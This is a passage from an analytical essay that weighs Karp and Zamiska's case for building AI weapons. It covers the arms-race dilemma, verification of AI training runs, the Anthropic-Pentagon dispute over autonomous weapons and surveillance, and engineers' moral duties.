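Hartung, a researcher on the arms industry, accepts that China will compete and thinks this counts against Karp. After 1945, opponents of international control over nuclear technology believed the United States could keep a permanent advantage. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Hartung argues that China has the money and talent to catch up in AI too, so "exclusive control" is a dream. He also lists technologies that were supposed to guarantee American victory, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to Reagan's missile shield.

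The nuclear comparison weakens the hope of a monopoly more than it weakens the case for building. The Soviet Union did build the bomb, and few people would have wanted it to be the only country that had one. But if monopolies don't last, building alone is worth less, because a country that builds to get the payoff of 4 in the prisoner's dilemma soon ends up with the 2.

Strategists disagree about this too. Alnajar, reviewing a collection of essays edited by the historian Hal Brands, reports that Brands considers American advantage "the bedrock of stability" in an age of very advanced AI. Another contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity, which would erase the advantage of being first. Alnajar points out that Brands himself believes first movers are "eventually overtaken", but applies this to America's rivals without addressing what it means for America.

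Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that trying to get far ahead might also provoke an attack. The paper opposes an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that China could not ignore a project that might give the United States lasting control over it, and would see the giant data centres the work requires. China could respond with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, because each power could sabotage another's bid for dominance.

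Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the 2023 pause because he thought it would benefit China. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that the United States strengthen its drone production and its supply of AI chips. It therefore supports much of what Karp and Zamiska want to build but rejects the attempt to monopolise the most powerful AI. Karp and Zamiska's new Manhattan Project is mostly for targeting systems and drones. These threaten China less than superintelligence would, so the risk of sabotage is probably lower, although the aim of exclusive control raises it somewhat.

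### Proving that a rival has stopped

If the world is a trust dilemma, being able to check what rivals are doing could be more valuable than another weapon. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws lessons from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side needed to inspect the other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared, rather than a scientific calculation. That year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

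Daley considers a bargain in which the United States and China declare in advance any AI training run above a certain amount of computing power and allow monitoring of it. Data centres are large and visible, and chips could produce tamper-evident records of their use. Neither country would have to stop developing AI, and each would get a warning before the other made a major advance.

Even a warning can strengthen the case for restraint. Suppose it lets a country that held back start catching up sooner, which raises its score for being left behind from 1 to 1.5. Restraint then becomes the better choice in the trust dilemma when p is above one third, not one half. But Daley expects the technical problems to make one another worse. Closer monitoring gives more assurance but also reveals more secrets. Better AI analysis makes cheating easier to catch but also lets inspectors infer things they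 weren't supposed to learn. The bargain works only if neither side believes that a small lead could become permanent, since a leader who expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to give any warning. That condition is easier to meet if Hartung and Leonard are right that leads fade.

Weapons would be harder to monitor than training runs. Much of the software in a drone does not need a giant data centre, and an inspector looking at the drone can't see whether it waits for human approval before firing. A software update could remove that requirement overnight. Governments could more easily check for large objects or agree on narrow rules about conduct. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one such rule in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can fully verify that promise, but it does not depend on trust alone, because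 both countries have their own reasons to keep it.

### A pause of six weeks

AI companies had already held back from some military work. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, and in early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, Mathews reported. Anthropic has since slowed development as well, after calling for a worldwide pause in the most advanced work, which Hahn judged "structurally unlikely" in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Smaller-scale research continues.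 Anthropic's model had been key to the Pentagon's preparations for the strikes on Iran earlier that year, according to Gioino (2026) in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, so a developer can slow its research while its existing products are used in war.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is probably so low partly because Anthropic's competitors have not stopped. Karp could fairly take it as evidence that one company's restraint achieves very little. But it also gives little support to his warning that restraint will be punished, because such a short delay gives China almost no advantage.

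## Hard power, liberal democracy and the duty of engineers

Karp and Zamiska argue that free societies survive because they can fight, and that Silicon Valley's software engineers therefore have a moral duty to help the state by building AI weapons. A reader can accept the factual claim about survival without accepting that engineers have this duty.

### Why democracies need force

Karp and Zamiska think the West forgot its need for hard power after the Cold War, when many people believed that liberal democracy had won for good. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had made this idea famous in 1989 as "the end of history". They say governments then retreated from ambitious technology, including military software, while talented engineers built shopping and photo apps.

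A good deal of historical evidence supports the factual claim. In 1940 Germany overran six democracies, from Norway to France, in less than three months, and Allied armies had to free them. Ukraine still has an elected government because its soldiers fought. But democracies also collapse from within, and military force does little to prevent that and can even cause it. Germany's own democracy fell in 1933 to a chancellor whom the president had lawfully appointed, and in 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew the government they were supposed to defend.

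Karp and Zamiska partly recognise this. They borrow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that leaders who break their promises to the public can provoke a crisis of legitimacy. They write that voters will forgive many failures, but not a "systemic inability to harness technology" for essential goods and services. Providing those goods and services is a better answer to internal collapse than any weapon, but this argument supports building hospital software as much as building drones.

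### Germany, Japan and the American umbrella

Karp and Zamiska make similar demands of allies. In its 22-point summary, Palantir calls for an end to Germany and Japan's post-war restraint. It describes Germany's disarmament as an overcorrection that is now hurting Europe, and warns that Japanese pacifism could shift the balance of power in Asia.

This account fits Japan better than Germany. Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war, and for decades its governments kept defence spending at about 1 per cent of national income. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and had nearly half a million troops in the 1980s. German forces shrank mainly after 1990, so complacency after the Cold War explains their weakness better than post-war restraint does. Both governments changed course in 2022, four years before Palantir's post, when Germany announced a special fund of €100 billion for its armed forces and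 Japan decided to raise its defence spending to 2 per cent.

Allies that agree they should rearm may still hesitate to use Palantir's software to do it. Görgen (2026), in *Palantir's 'Manifesto' and the Digital Sovereignty of Other Nations*, asks readers to imagine a Brazilian company with ties to Brazilian intelligence that runs public systems in the United States while declaring its duty to defend Brazil. He expects Washington would summon the ambassador and open investigations. Karp and Zamiska could reply that they treat the United States and its allies as one side, but this would reassure an ally only while it agrees with Washington.

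### From needing weapons to owing them

Karp and Zamiska begin their moral argument by complaining that reluctant engineers enjoy the American security umbrella "but are responsible for none of its costs". This complaint relies on what philosophers call the principle of fair play. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from a common scheme in which others accept burdens owe a fair share in return. The principle helps explain why dodging taxes or fares is wrong.

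Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people can't create an obligation in others by giving them benefits they never requested. He argued that if neighbours set up a public-address system and take turns running it, someone who has enjoyed the broadcasts does not owe them a day's work. National defence matters far more than neighbourhood entertainment, so the objection may fail in that case. But even if Nozick is wrong, Karp and Zamiska still have to show what an engineer's fair share is.

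The phrase "none of its costs" is false if it means money, because engineers pay taxes, and well-paid ones pay a lot. If it means the risk of being killed, an engineer who writes targeting software in an office doesn't share that risk either. National service would spread the risk more fairly, and Palantir's summary proposes considering a move in that direction, but that duty would fall on everyone, not just programmers.

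Karp and Zamiska single out engineers because their skills are rare and because federal money helped to create their industry. Rare skills matter most when nobody else will do the work, but Palantir's takeover of Google's role in Project Maven shows that somebody else often will. Collins (2026), in *The Brains of the Firm; or a lack thereof?*, a hostile reply to the 22 points, accepts that Silicon Valley owes a debt for the federal money, but says it owes that debt to the public whose taxes paid for the research. He wants companies to repay it by releasing their tools to everyone.

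The book's history allows for that kind of answer. In November 1944 President Roosevelt wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of the wartime research office, about using the lessons of military science in peacetime. Karp and Zamiska say he wanted scientists to advance public health and national welfare, among other things. They also complain that medical breakthroughs and education reform had to wait while engineers built food-delivery apps. By this reasoning, an engineer who leaves an advertising company to work on cancer has repaid the debt.

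Karp and Zamiska's moral argument supports work on weapons in particular only if defence is the most urgent need and more engineers would make a real difference to it. Those two claims depend on their arguments about deterrence and rivals, so the moral argument can't make up for weaknesses there. It does support the more modest conclusion that people who rely on an army shouldn't treat all work for it as shameful, and that an engineer who turns down such work should have a better reason than the disapproval of friends.

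### Who still refuses

Karp and Zamiska draw their evidence of refusal from three companies. Google gave up its Project Maven contract in 2018 after its staff protested. In 2019 Microsoft employees objected to supplying soldiers with virtual headsets, writing that they "did not sign up to develop weapons", but Microsoft went ahead. OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, then changed its policy in early 2024, and protesters gathered outside its San Francisco office. By the time the book came out, only Google had given up a contract because of a protest. The month the book came out, Google removed a promise not to build AI for weapons from its published principles.

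Karp and Zamiska also wrote that it was "not clear" whether the companies behind large language models would permit military use. By late 2026, most of the leading American companies did. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal meant for more than three million service members, employees and contractors, has offered Google's Gemini since December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material, and OpenAI's version is for paperwork such as planning and logistics. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that people using the targeting system Maven now work with ChatGPT and Grok too.

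The Pentagon has also tightened its terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use". Karp and Zamiska have persuaded executives more fully than staff, and some engineers still object. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon.

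A lack of willing engineers may not be the Pentagon's main problem. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous official who estimated that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents. This is only one person's estimate, but it fits Karp and Zamiska's separate argument that government should learn from Silicon Valley's way of working.

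### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic is the hardest case for Karp and Zamiska because it wanted to work with the military. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Claude became the first leading AI model on classified government networks through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

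The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute. Anthropic's military terms allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human intervention. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

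In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Hegseth met him on 24 February 2026, called the concerns "understandable" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February.

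Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then applied the label and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

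Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes but called the wider measures "illegal and baseless". She also found it contradictory that the government had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before declaring it a danger.

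On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the label by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the California judge found that Anthropic can't interfere with a model it has already delivered, while Katsas was worried about how it might design one.

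Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Seventeen former officials, including the national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

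Meanwhile the Pentagon found other suppliers. Michael told Vincent and other reporters in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude, and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. He also said soldiers liked the new versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", though he had reason to say so during a lawsuit. The speed of the switch is strong evidence that one company's refusal does not leave the country defenceless, and it makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had a veto over how the military fights. The Pentagon would have a more serious problem if every leading company set the same limits. That possibility may help to explain why it punished Anthropic so severely instead of just changing suppliers.

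### Elected government or the maker

Hegseth and Trump argue that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Commanders also need to know that a supplier won't dispute the terms during a war. According to Clearinghouse, Katsas treated weighing the risks of a new technology as part of the defence secretary's job. Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

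The argument for the maker starts from the fact that it knows its product. It can state the product's limits without trying to run the buyer's operations, as a manufacturer does when it won't certify its brakes above a certain speed. Anthropic also relies on the freedom any seller has to set the terms of a sale. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs. The former officials wrote in their brief that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have the capability for mass domestic surveillance, or how it could use that capability lawfully.

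Both sides have a point, but about different limits. Whether Claude can be trusted to choose a target is a technical question that Anthropic is probably best placed to answer, and that limit should end once testing shows that the model is reliable. Whether the state should conduct mass surveillance of its citizens is a political question. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth has special authority to answer it, and Congress should decide. Until Congress passes a law on such surveillance, "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to the officials who want the tool.

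Karp makes a similar distinction, since he wants the military to have wide freedom and domestic agencies to face restrictions. He has also warned that technology companies that refuse to work with the military risk being nationalised. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes this warning somewhat more credible, although forcing a company to sell its products is much milder than taking it over. But the warning gives companies a self-interested reason to cooperate, not a moral one. It also fits poorly with the book's preface, in which Karp and Zamiska credit the West with protecting "individual rights against state encroachment".

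### Software turned on citizens

Palantir also supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Critics fear that tools that combine scattered records to find enemies abroad will work equally well on people at home. Majmurek (2026) objects in the Polish essay *Manifest Palantira* that the 22 points combine full surveillance of society with no democratic control over technology oligarchs.

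Karp answers that Palantir's software protects civil liberties because it restricts who can see which data and records what each user does. These controls are an advantage over officials emailing spreadsheets to one another. But a record prevents abuse only if someone with power over the agency reads it and acts. An agency can also follow every rule in the system while pursuing the wrong people under an unjust policy. Karp's support for legal limits on domestic AI is a better answer, because the limits would bind the agency no matter who supplied its software.

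Critics also make the broader charge that the 22 points are authoritarian. Common Dreams' *'One of The Scariest Things I Have Seen'* (2026) reported that scholars were alarmed by what it called a "technofascist" manifesto. Critics can point to passages that rank cultures and, in Görgen's reading, dismiss ethical debate about military technology as "theatrical", which is how authoritarian politicians often talk.

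The label fits the weapons argument less well, because democracies have always armed themselves and Karp and Zamiska describe their commitment to liberalism, individual rights and fairness as "firm and uncontroversial". Majmurek's complaint about control is more useful than the label because it raises practical questions, such as who can inspect Palantir's systems and who can switch them off.

### A national project without a description

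Karp and Zamiska say that engineers have a duty to defend the country and to help articulate a national project. They ask what America values and stands for, but critics object that they never define the project. They could fairly reply that a liberal society shouldn't take its purpose from two executives, and that they hoped to start a discussion. But if elections settle the national purpose, the engineers' duty is to help with whatever the current government wants. If an engineer built a system for one president's purposes, the next president would use it for others, and the book's appeal to a shared project gives engineers little guidance on when to stop helping.

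Sympathetic readers have also had reservations about Karp and Zamiska's book, and some appear in the praise that the publisher selected to open the paperback. The Financial Times called the book "fascinating, if at times disturbing". The New Yorker described it as "equal parts company lore, jeremiad and homily" and found it most cogent on how Silicon Valley had failed the nation. The Irish Times thought that even ardent pacifists should consider its arguments.

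The historian Niall Ferguson, an admirer, called Karp's philosophy "uncompromisingly national-liberal". Its nationalism and liberalism conflict when an engineer refuses to work on weapons, because a liberal has to defend the engineer's right to do so even if a nationalist can call the refusal a failure of duty.
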